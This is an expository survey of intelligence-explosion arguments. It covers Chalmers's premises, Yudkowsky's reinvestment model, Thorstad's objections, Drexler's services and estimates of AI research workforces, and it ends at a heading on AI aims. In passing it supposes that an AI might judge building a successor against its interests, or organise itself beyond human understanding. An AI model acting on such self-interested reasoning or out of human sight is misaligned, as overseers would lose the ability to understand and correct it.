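The table compares AI with the other proposed routes to superhuman intelligence. The entries are rough, particularly for technologies that do not exist yet.

| Route | Time for one generation | Copying | Speed | Editing the design | Dependence on human bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Months between models | As easy as copying a file | Rises with better hardware | Designers can change every part of the training | None |
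| Emulation | Unknown; no human brain scanned and run so far | As easy as copying a file | Rises with better hardware | Hard, because nobody designed the brain | Only for the original scan |
| Biological enhancement | About 25 years for inherited changes | Not for adult minds or their skills | Limited by neurons | Slow, and risky to the child | Complete |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Years of trials and surgery | The device, but not the user | Limited by the brain | The device can change; the brain mostly cannot | Complete |
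| Networks of people and computers | Months for software, decades for institutions | The software, but not the members | Limited by human communication | Rules and software can change; people change slowly | Nearly complete |

AI and genetic enhancement differ most in generation time. A genetically enhanced child born in 2026 who becomes a researcher at 25 could begin working on the next round of enhancement in 2051. If AI developers release a new model every four months, they will have released 75 by then. If each were 10 per cent better than the last, the final model would be more than a thousand times better than the first, by whatever measure is used.

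This comparison overstates how fast AI improves, because many releases only refine an earlier model, people still do part of the work, and a new chip factory takes years to build. A full round of improvement might take two years instead of four months, but twelve rounds would still fit into one human generation. Laboratory methods might someday compress several generations of human selection into a few years, but the resulting child would still need an education.

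Being able to copy what a machine has learned matters about as much, because training a human expert produces only one expert, and the next has to start from the beginning. Much like Solomonoff before him, Kurzweil thought the ability to share knowledge at very high speed was perhaps machines' most important advantage over people. He also noted that electronic signals travel at close to the speed of light, about three million times as fast as nerve signals, which move at about a hundred metres a second. As with Vinge's fast minds, this speed helps less when a project has to wait for physical tests.

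Interfaces and networks do badly in the comparison because they still rely on the brain to do the thinking. A chip that sends information to a brain ten times faster does not make the brain think ten times faster. Fisher and Severini report Bostrom's similar argument that biology might eventually produce a superintelligence but would remain limited by the mechanics of living cells.

Brain emulation is the only close rival to AGI as the expected cause. Emulations could be as fast and as easy to copy as AI, so speed and ease of copying favour software over biological brains but do not favour AGI over emulation. The two differ in how well their designs can be edited and in how soon engineers could build them.

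### What machine learning changed

Machine learning did the most to settle that practical question. In 2012 a neural network trained on about a million labelled photographs won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017 the company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi and learned to play them by playing against itself. It beat the strongest existing program in each game.

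These results removed Vinge's main reason for preferring the human route, which was that evolution had already solved the hardest problems and engineers might not be able to solve them again. Engineers did not have to, because a fairly simple training method found solutions that they could not have written down, and it worked in one field after another. Companies could also get better results by paying for more computing and data, while no comparable spending would produce a scanned human mind.

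Kurzweil expected brain research to be an important source of the software for AGI. In 2005 he predicted that within two decades scientists would understand in detail how all regions of the brain work. Neuroscientists are still nowhere near that, but AI has advanced fairly close to his schedule for AGI without it.

Machine learning also weakened one of the arguments for AGI. Earlier writers imagined a machine reading its own program and improving it line by line. A trained neural network consists of billions of numbers that no one wrote or fully understands, much like a scanned brain. Its designers usually can't find a faulty idea inside the network and correct it, but they can change the training and run it again from the beginning. This still gives AI an advantage over emulation, though a smaller one than it seemed to have in 2007.

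Fisher and Severini report another doubt, raised by the economist Daron Acemoglu: a system that learns from human behaviour may only reproduce it, and so be unable to improve itself past the human level. AlphaZero had already avoided this problem in games, where a program can check whether it has won. Results in mathematics and programming can be checked in similar ways, and the best AI systems now do work in both that few experts could match. Acemoglu's doubt is stronger in areas such as management, where results are hard to score.

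### Does it have to be a single agent?

Most of these writers pictured one general machine that works on its successor. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had disagreed with Vinge about confining superhuman machines, thought this was a mistake. He set out an alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

Drexler began with the work of AI researchers, who choose a problem, collect data, propose a design, train it, test it and fix what went wrong. Software can take over these jobs one at a time. He called each piece of software a service, meaning a system that does a defined task within fixed limits on time and computing and then stops.

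A hospital might want a program to read a new kind of scan. One service would turn the request into a specification. Others would collect images, train several candidate networks and try to make them fail, and the hospital's staff would choose among those that passed. No part of this process would plan anything for the hospital beyond its own task. If somebody asked for a better training service, the same process could supply it, and that service would then help build the next one.

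This is recursive improvement, but no single system improves itself. A complete enough set of services could develop a new one for any task that came up, so together they would have all the abilities of an AGI. Whether the whole set counts as "an AGI" depends on where one draws the boundary of the machine. The distinction matters in practice, though, because Omohundro's drives apply to systems with open-ended goals, which Drexler's services lack.

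The usual reply is that agents, systems that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal, would outcompete services. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that an agent acts faster because it doesn't wait for a person, and learns more because it can choose what to try next. Suppose one round of research takes 100 hours, of which people spend 10 deciding what to do. Services that work ninety times faster cut the other 90 hours to one, so the round takes 11 hours. An agent that also makes the decisions, at the same speed, finishes in a little over one hour, so its owner can complete about ten times as many rounds as a more cautious rival who uses services.

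Drexler could answer that people need to make only the few decisions that matter, and that customers like predictable products. Both points are reasonable, but competition would push firms to count fewer and fewer decisions as important.

Events since 2019 partly support Drexler and partly support his critics. Drexler expected general ability to come from many specialised systems, but the leading companies built single models that can translate, write programs and plan, and then sold them as agents, which favours his critics. But these models mostly work as many separate copies on limited jobs, and several companies run them. This differs considerably from one machine with a long-term goal of its own. In 2010, Sandberg drew a related distinction between a singularity that starts with one system or small group and one that spreads through the whole economy.

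The four-step claim requires only machines that can automate AI research, and Drexler gave good reasons to think a collection of narrower systems could do that.

### Contested histories of technology

Even a machine that can do AI research might not transform society. Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, argue that people who expect it to are relying on a view of history as well as technical knowledge. Such people have to believe that past technology followed a pattern, that the pattern will continue, and that new ideas will appear faster than obstacles to further progress. If obstacles appear faster than ideas, progress stagnates. Knowing how neural networks work does not make someone an expert on which will happen.

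The American historian Henry Adams made an early and confident forecast of accelerating progress. In 1904 he worked out a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate of coal mining, and he later applied it to thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Fisher and Severini also doubt the expert surveys that Bostrom used in place of Kurzweil's curves. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, and only 31 per cent of those asked in the more recent survey replied. The answers may partly reflect how popular the singularity already was with that audience.

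They cite economists who found in 2020 that the productivity of research may be halving about every 13 years, which is evidence against constant acceleration. A society would then need to double its number of researchers every 13 years to keep progress steady. This counts against Kurzweil's law, but its effect on the argument for AGI is mixed. It means that each machine researcher would achieve less than its human predecessors did, but also that human researchers will eventually be too few, while machines might become numerous enough.

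Their criticism most weakens arguments based on long-run historical trends. The claim that copying a file takes less time than raising a child doesn't depend on a disputed reading of the past. It is harder to estimate how much faster a million copied researchers would make progress, and history is a limited guide because no earlier technology could do research by itself.

Fisher and Severini add that belief in AGI can help bring it about, since companies and governments that expect a rival to build it will spend heavily to do so first. By 2019 machine learning was attracting far more of this money than brain emulation ever had. This spending may partly explain why AGI looks closer than the alternatives, whether or not it would have the effects its backers expect.

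## The argument from human-level to vastly superhuman AI (2010 to 2024)

Whether AGI would have the effects its backers expect depends largely on how much AI improves after someone builds it, but Good's 1965 argument had no premise about the size of those improvements. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument from numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

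Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

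Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100. He measures intelligence by what a system does, so people who deny that machines can be conscious could still accept the conclusion.

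Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers (2012) gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone who asks about it must live on a planet where it did. Progress in machine learning has since supported the premise better than either argument.

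### Methods that engineers can extend

Chalmers bases the second premise on what he calls an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, because getting better at reproducing does not lead to more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, because beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation only copies the same mind more closely.

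Machine learning looks much more promising. Developers can improve a network's learning procedure or train it for longer, which is probably how they would have reached the human level.

It would be a remarkable coincidence if AI stopped improving at the human level, either because nothing more intelligent is possible or because humans are not clever enough to build it.

The second premise spans a larger gap in ability than it seems to. Chalmers's "AI" need only match an average person, who could not do AI research, while AI+ surpasses every scientist alive. Human researchers might therefore have to do most of the work of getting from AI to AI+.

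The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that the second premise requires only a small extension of a method. He expected later machines to find new methods, so the third premise does not depend on extending the original method.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is that AI slightly more intelligent than the best human would lead to AI as far above us as we are above mice. Chalmers supports it with the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

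Let G₀ be human intelligence and G₁ the intelligence of the first machine to exceed it, and let δ = G₁/G₀. If the thesis is true, a designer δ times as intelligent as people can design a machine at least δ times as intelligent as the best that people could design. So G₂ is at least δG₁, and after n rounds

Gₙ ≥ δⁿG₀.

If δ is 1.1, a gain of 10 per cent per round, machines pass a hundred times the human level in the 49th round.

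Chalmers also considers what would happen if the thesis failed and a gain of 10 per cent led to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table compares these two cases with one in between, where each gain is 2 per cent smaller than the one before (10 per cent, then 9.8, then about 9.6). Human intelligence is set at 1 in the table.

| Rounds | Gain stays at 10% | Gain shrinks slowly | Gain halves |
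|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 22 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 68 | 1.21 |
| Ceiling | None | About 131 | About 1.21 |

When the gains halve, intelligence soon levels off at about 1.21. When the gains shrink slowly, intelligence also levels off, but at a level that might still count as superintelligence. Diminishing returns therefore defeat the third premise only if they diminish quickly. Early evidence might not show which case applies, because the first two columns are still close after ten rounds but differ by a factor of about 200 after a hundred.

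These numbers depend on a meaningful scale of intelligence. If someone measures the machines in the second column by 1 − 1/G instead of G, their scores approach 1 and never pass it, although the machines are the same. Chalmers accepts that his argument works on some scales and fails on others, and asks for one that fits our ordinary judgements of intelligence. That standard is hard to apply where it matters most, because people have little experience of judging minds far above their own.

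His evidence for the thesis is thin. He observes that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, can't show that large gains will continue over many rounds. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. It is also unclear whether the difference between Turing and an average person was small, or whether the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves. These objections defeat the example but don't show that the thesis is false.

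In his reply, Chalmers recounts a parody of Good's argument by a teacher in one of his audiences. If people could train a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher, that superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and a pupil's brain can absorb only so much. AI designers have an advantage because they can give the next system a larger "brain", but the parody shows that an ability to improve others doesn't have to lead to an explosion.

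Chalmers argued that even if the thesis failed and machines could not become much more intelligent, they could still become faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what took hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, five years. It would have to work about 158 million times as fast as the whole project. He thought it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. The example is extreme, but it shows how a machine could be vastly more capable than people without having a deeper kind of mind.

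### If intelligence is not one thing

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, especially one that applies to both humans and machines. Chalmers shows that the argument does not depend on this assumption. It requires a self-amplifying ability G, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. It also requires a second ability H that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough.

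For example, G could be programming ability and H could be scientific reasoning. Suppose machines need 1,000 times the human level of programming ability to reach 100 times the human level of scientific reasoning. At 10 per cent per round, that takes 73 rounds instead of 49. If they need a million times the human level of programming ability, it takes 145 rounds. So a loose connection between the two abilities only delays the result, provided that G keeps growing. If G stops at 131 times the human level, machines would not reach 100 times the human level of scientific reasoning in either case.

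This avoids the objection about measuring intelligence, but it raises the question of which abilities rise together. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, but this may not be true of machines. Chalmers thinks scientific ability is more likely to rise with design ability than wisdom or happiness is. He adds that a better designer might create happy machines without being happy itself.

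The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be biased towards human concerns. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something we care about. This is a good answer, because a machine that was vastly superhuman only at science and strategy would still matter a great deal.

### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers grouped the ways in which the argument could fail:

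- Structural obstacles would prevent any ability from amplifying itself for long. Humans might be near the highest possible intelligence or unable to build anything better than themselves, or returns might diminish.
- Correlation obstacles would leave machines excellent at one self-amplifying ability, such as programming, but not at much else.
- Manifestation obstacles would keep people or machines from using an ability they had. These are the defeaters, and they include disasters, shortages of energy or money, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

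One structural worry is that designers could get stuck on a design that no small change improves, even though a very different design would be better. Chalmers replied that designers, unlike natural selection, can notice a promising design that is quite different from the current one and "leap" to it.

Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation was the most likely defeater. People might prefer not to build AI+, or AI+ might decide that creating a successor was against its interests, a possibility that had also worried Good. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent AI, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power might then build it first.

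The phrase "absent defeaters" makes the premises easier to defend but the conclusion less useful as a forecast. Chalmers admits that resource limits could count either as unfavourable circumstances or as evidence that the ability never existed. If a shortage of electricity counts as a defeater, his conclusion could be true even if no superintelligence ever appeared.

### Yudkowsky on reinvesting intelligence

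In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how large the gains would be. An AI can use its mental work to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more such work. He called the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and again compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to.

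In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k (the average number of new fissions each fission caused) was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The rise was slow because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that came out late. If all the neutrons had come out at once, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The speed of an intelligence explosion would likewise depend on both the size of each improvement and how soon it took effect.

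Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1, perhaps because a mind needs exponentially more work for each equal gain. If w units of work yield a gain of ln(w), then 1,000 units yield about 6.908. Reinvesting that gain raises the yield only to about 6.915, and further reinvestment adds almost nothing.

In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. Many AI systems join the world economy, and growth speeds up gradually because each system contributes only a tiny part of the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.

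In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the delays are short. The AI improves its own software or rents existing computers instead of waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky notes that a gain of 0.1 per cent every hour is far better than a hundredfold gain after a year. The hourly gains would compound to more than 6,000-fold in a year, but only if the AI kept finding opportunities to improve for that long.

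In his example of an explosion, the AI eventually gains the ability to predict protein structures and uses it to build molecular factories. This part has dated badly, because DeepMind's AlphaFold program largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020 without being generally intelligent, and this did not lead to molecular factories.

### What evolution can and cannot show

No self-improving AI existed for Yudkowsky to study, so he looked for evidence in human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. He would have expected a much larger difference if every step towards human intelligence had required exponentially more hardware.

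The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought our ancestors little benefit, a mutation that made brains more efficient should have led to smaller brains that did the same work with less energy. Brains grew instead, so better ways of thinking probably made additional brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky concludes that returns did not diminish sharply on the way to human intelligence.

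One objection is that natural selection may have acted much more strongly on brains later in human evolution, which could hide falling returns. Yudkowsky answers that a mutation with too small a benefit would rarely spread. Even one that gives its carriers a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population, and needs about 875 generations to do so in a population of half a million.

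The evidence is much weaker on how large the returns were. Humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees did not, partly because humans are numerous and can pass on what they learn. Yudkowsky accepts that language might have been a gain that later minds could not repeat, but he suspects it could be improved a lot, since people cannot copy skills directly into one another's heads.

The record also ends at the human level, so it can't show what would happen beyond that. And it contains no example of the self-improvement loop, because our ancestors did not redesign their own brains.

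Yudkowsky tries to bridge this last gap by reasoning that if steady pressure from natural selection produced steady gains, a mind that applied its own growing intelligence to the task would speed up. Suppose intelligence I rises at a constant rate c when the effort is constant. If the effort is proportional to I, then

dI/dt = cI,

which gives exponential growth, fast or slow depending on c.

Bostrom made a stronger assumption in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Thorstad explains, Bostrom calculates the growth rate of intelligence (I) by dividing design effort by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further improvements. If effort rises in proportion to I while recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the growth rate is proportional to I², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. Bostrom justified the falling recalcitrance by supposing that capacity had doubled every 18 months under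 roughly constant effort, as in Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant. By 2014, each doubling took chip makers about eighteen times as much research as it had in 1971.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad thinks the claim that growth will be sustained and accelerate over many orders of magnitude is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He gives four further reasons to doubt it.

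He argues first that good ideas get harder to find. Research is like fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drug approvals in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Machine researchers would face the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject itself.

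The best reply is that research effort might grow faster than the difficulty of making progress. Suppose each doubling of AI ability needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, but also doubles the work the machines can do. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so progress speeds up even though ideas are getting harder to find. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much work, it takes 25 per cent longer than the last, and progress slows. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson of Forethought Research co-wrote in response to Thorstad's paper and similar criticism, develops another model of when strong growth would occur. Researchers have since tried to measure which case applies to AI.

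The reply assumes that twice as many machine researchers do about twice as much research. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a critic objected that AI copies are identical, whereas each new human researcher brings different ideas and training. Davidson's co-author answered that copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, and that a company that keeps hiring people eventually has to accept less talented ones. The critic agreed that a few copies of a talented engineer would be useful, but thought a company staffed entirely by her copies would share all her blind spots and become a "groupthink factory". Both effects are plausible, and a thousand copies might be excellent at running a thousand planned experiments but much less than a thousand times as good as one at thinking of a new approach.

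Thorstad's second objection concerns bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up and the rest does not, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. AI research might have to wait for chip factories, power stations or long experiments, just as Vinge's fast minds have to wait for physical tests. Yudkowsky's answer is that an intelligent system would look for ways around an obstacle and choose improvements that avoid long delays, such as better software. This might not always work, because testing new software can require a lot of computing. Thorstad writes in his summary that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion, but his calculation shows only that it would limit the speed, and research that ran ten times faster would still do a decade's work in a year.

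The third objection is that growth eventually meets physical limits. The smallest parts of the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they use too much power, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics rules out infinite growth, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are near the limit. If they were, evolution would have had to stop, by chance, close to the best possible mind. This is a persuasive argument that intelligence could go far beyond ours, but it doesn't show how quickly machines could get there.

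Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research that found exponential growth in computing power brought only steady improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil.

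Part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale. Progress in chess and Go was measured in Elo ratings. Every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. The other examples are harder to dismiss this way. Yudkowsky would add that better algorithms often matter more than better hardware, and Davidson's co-author notes that extra computing power can run more researchers in parallel instead of making one researcher cleverer. That last reply is the strongest, but it supports an explosion in the amount of research more directly than an explosion in intelligence.

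Several of these replies defend a weaker claim than Chalmers's conclusion. *Rebooting the singularity* separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly produce changes that matter for safety. Neither position implies that machines will ever be as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice.

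That doubt concerns the third premise, on which Chalmers's argument depends most. Thorstad's objections are compatible with modest gains beyond the human level. They mainly challenge the claim that large gains can continue for dozens of rounds, and Chalmers offers little support for that claim besides the proportionality thesis. He himself called the thesis the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it.

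## What a vastly superhuman machine intelligence would imply (2014 to 2026)

Chalmers described the end point of his argument only as a mind as far above us as we are above mice. Bostrom was more specific in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, distinguishing three forms of superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence can do all that a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". The speed and quality forms roughly match Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity, respectively.

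Companies, governments and universities already do things that no single person could, so outperforming them is a harder test for a machine than outperforming an individual. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), informally describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests that such systems could supplant companies, nations or civilisation as a whole.

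### What an organisation cannot do

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) repeats Bostrom's example of an emulation running 10,000 times as fast as a brain. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

An organisation with enough staff can also do a thousand years of work in a day, but only if the work can be divided among them. When each step depends on the one before, extra people don't help. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact online. A person who worked ten times as fast would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner.

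The guide also points out that organisations react slowly. If somebody steals chewing gum from a large shop, the company can respond only as fast as the nearest employee, who follows procedures that managers worked out months or years earlier. In the five seconds the thief takes to reach the door, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would have the equivalent of about 14 hours to think up a new response.

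A collective superintelligence would be more like an organisation, but its members could be copies with the same skills and the same goal. Some kinds of AI could also share memories directly. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) adds that AI systems might organise themselves in ways too complex for people to take part in or understand.

It is hard to say how much a bigger collective would achieve, because people disagree about why science has not gained more from its own growth. One member of the reading group estimated that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't read or even notice most of what others discover. A graphene researcher replied that the easy experiments run out. The first graphene experiments needed little more than a sheet of the material and a few wires, but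 a publishable one now needed several layers stacked very precisely. Machines that share everything they learn would gain enormously if poor communication is the problem, but would face the same difficult experiments as people if the easy ones have run out. Nobody in the discussion had evidence to decide between these explanations.

Quality is the hardest advantage for an organisation to match by hiring. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that human thought, even in groups and with technology, depends on the brain, which has limited memory, energy and signalling speed. A thousand people born without colour vision can't sort red tomatoes from green ones by eye, though a small child can. But they could build an instrument to measure the colour, so a group can sometimes compensate when all its members lack an ability. Nobody knows how often people could compensate in this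 way for lacking a superintelligence's abilities.

Bostrom thought each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so they would differ most in what they could do soon after people built them.

### A workforce of millions

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers with today's computing power.

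The estimate is a division. AI systems read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ of them a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. So

10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

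The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. If it needed a hundred times as many tokens for a day's work, the same computers would support 200,000 researchers. The calculation also counts all of the company's capacity for running models, though some of it has to serve customers.

Twenty million researchers might achieve less than 10,000 times as much as 2,000, because they would duplicate one another's work and compete for the chips they need for experiments. If output rose only with the square root of their number, they would achieve 100 times as much, which would still be a huge change.

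Machine labour could become abundant even if the best systems stopped getting more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues conservatively expect the computing cost of a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

### What more intelligence would buy

In his short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) suggested that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If he is right, adding more brain power should speed up almost everything.

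Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, considered how far this would go in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Economists call the extra output from one more worker the marginal return to labour. It is low when something else is in short supply. For example, an air force gains little from another pilot if it has run out of planes. Amodei proposed studying the marginal return to intelligence in the same way, by asking what else runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

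He expected high returns in biology. He guessed that the field makes about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. A small number of people make them, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some of the discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He concluded that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

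The evidence for this is suggestive. Scientists who have made one famous discovery also get more money and better students, so their later success may not be due to skill alone. CRISPR also stands out only in hindsight, because in 1990 a cleverer biologist would have had to pick it out from thousands of other curious facts about bacteria.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) similarly forecast a century of progress in a decade for technology as a whole. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, which would multiply it roughly fifty-fold in a century. Under their model, which allows for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find, achieving the same progress in a decade would require effort to grow about 600-fold. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario,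 in which AI research effort grows fivefold a year after matching human effort, it rises about ten million-fold in ten years.

The gap between 10,000 and ten million leaves plenty of room for error, but only if thought can substitute for laboratories and factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that researchers with unlimited time to think would design far better experiments and get more from existing data, and that average progress could be very fast even if a few fields made none. This is true, but it makes "a century of progress" less impressive than it sounds, because advances in mathematics and computer science would count towards the century even if cancer patients waited as long as ever for new drugs.

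### Where thinking faster doesn't help

Bostrom wrote that a falling teacup would seem to his emulation to take several hours to land, although at 10,000 times human speed a fall of one metre would seem to last about 75 minutes. A fast mind would also have to wait for cells to divide and animals to age. Running many experiments at once doesn't remove the wait when each depends on the result of the last.

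Some questions also need equipment that doesn't exist yet. Amodei notes that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, so a superintelligent physicist might still need a bigger accelerator. Construction could speed up later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to build factories that build more robots, until industrial output doubles every few years or even every few months, though people would have to help build the first of these robots.

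Chaotic systems limit forecasting in a different way, because small errors in measurement grow exponentially. If the starting error is ε, the largest tolerable error is Δ and errors grow at a rate λ, a forecast stays useful for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε).

If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once they have grown a thousandfold, it lasts about 20 days. Measuring the weather a thousand times more accurately would add only another 20 days, and thinking harder about the same measurements would add very little. A superintelligence might not need the forecast, though, if it could build things that work in any weather.

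Some problems are hard for every computer. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Mathematicians have also proved that the number of steps needed for perfect play in chess, extended to boards of any size, grows exponentially with the size of the board. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a million times faster can increase n by only about 20 in the same time. But an imperfect solution is often good enough, and chess programs beat every human without playing perfectly. Many other problems only seem hard because nobody has found a better method. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations by AI of the exponential time hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how hard certain logic problems must be.

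Human institutions also impose delays. A machine can write an application for a new power station in a second, but neighbours can still object, and a court may take two years to hear the objections.

### A drug, stage by stage

The table shows the stages of developing an imaginary drug over twelve years, using invented but roughly realistic figures. It divides each stage into thinking, which a fast machine could reduce to almost nothing, and waiting or physical work, which it could not.

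| Stage | Thinking and paperwork (years) | Waiting and physical work (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Find something in the body to act on | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Design and make a molecule | 1 | 1 |
| Test it on cells and animals | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Small trials for safety and dose | 1 | 2 |
| Large trial | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Regulator's review | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

Thinking ten times as fast cuts the twelve years to seven and a half. Thinking infinitely fast saves only another six months.

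Greater intelligence could save more time by producing better drugs. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. By a common rule of thumb, each half of a trial needs 16/d² patients, where d is the benefit divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients in each half, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25.

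But doctors would learn little about rare side effects from 25 patients. They would need to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. Some benefits are also slow to appear. A trial of a drug against ageing might have to run for decades unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted the result. Amodei points out that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, but the virus was spreading so quickly that researchers soon had enough infections to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated participants.

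Even if each drug took seven years, laboratories could work on a thousand at once, as long as they could find enough volunteers. Medicine might therefore make several decades of progress in ten years, with hardly any of it reaching patients in the first five.

### Why intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims

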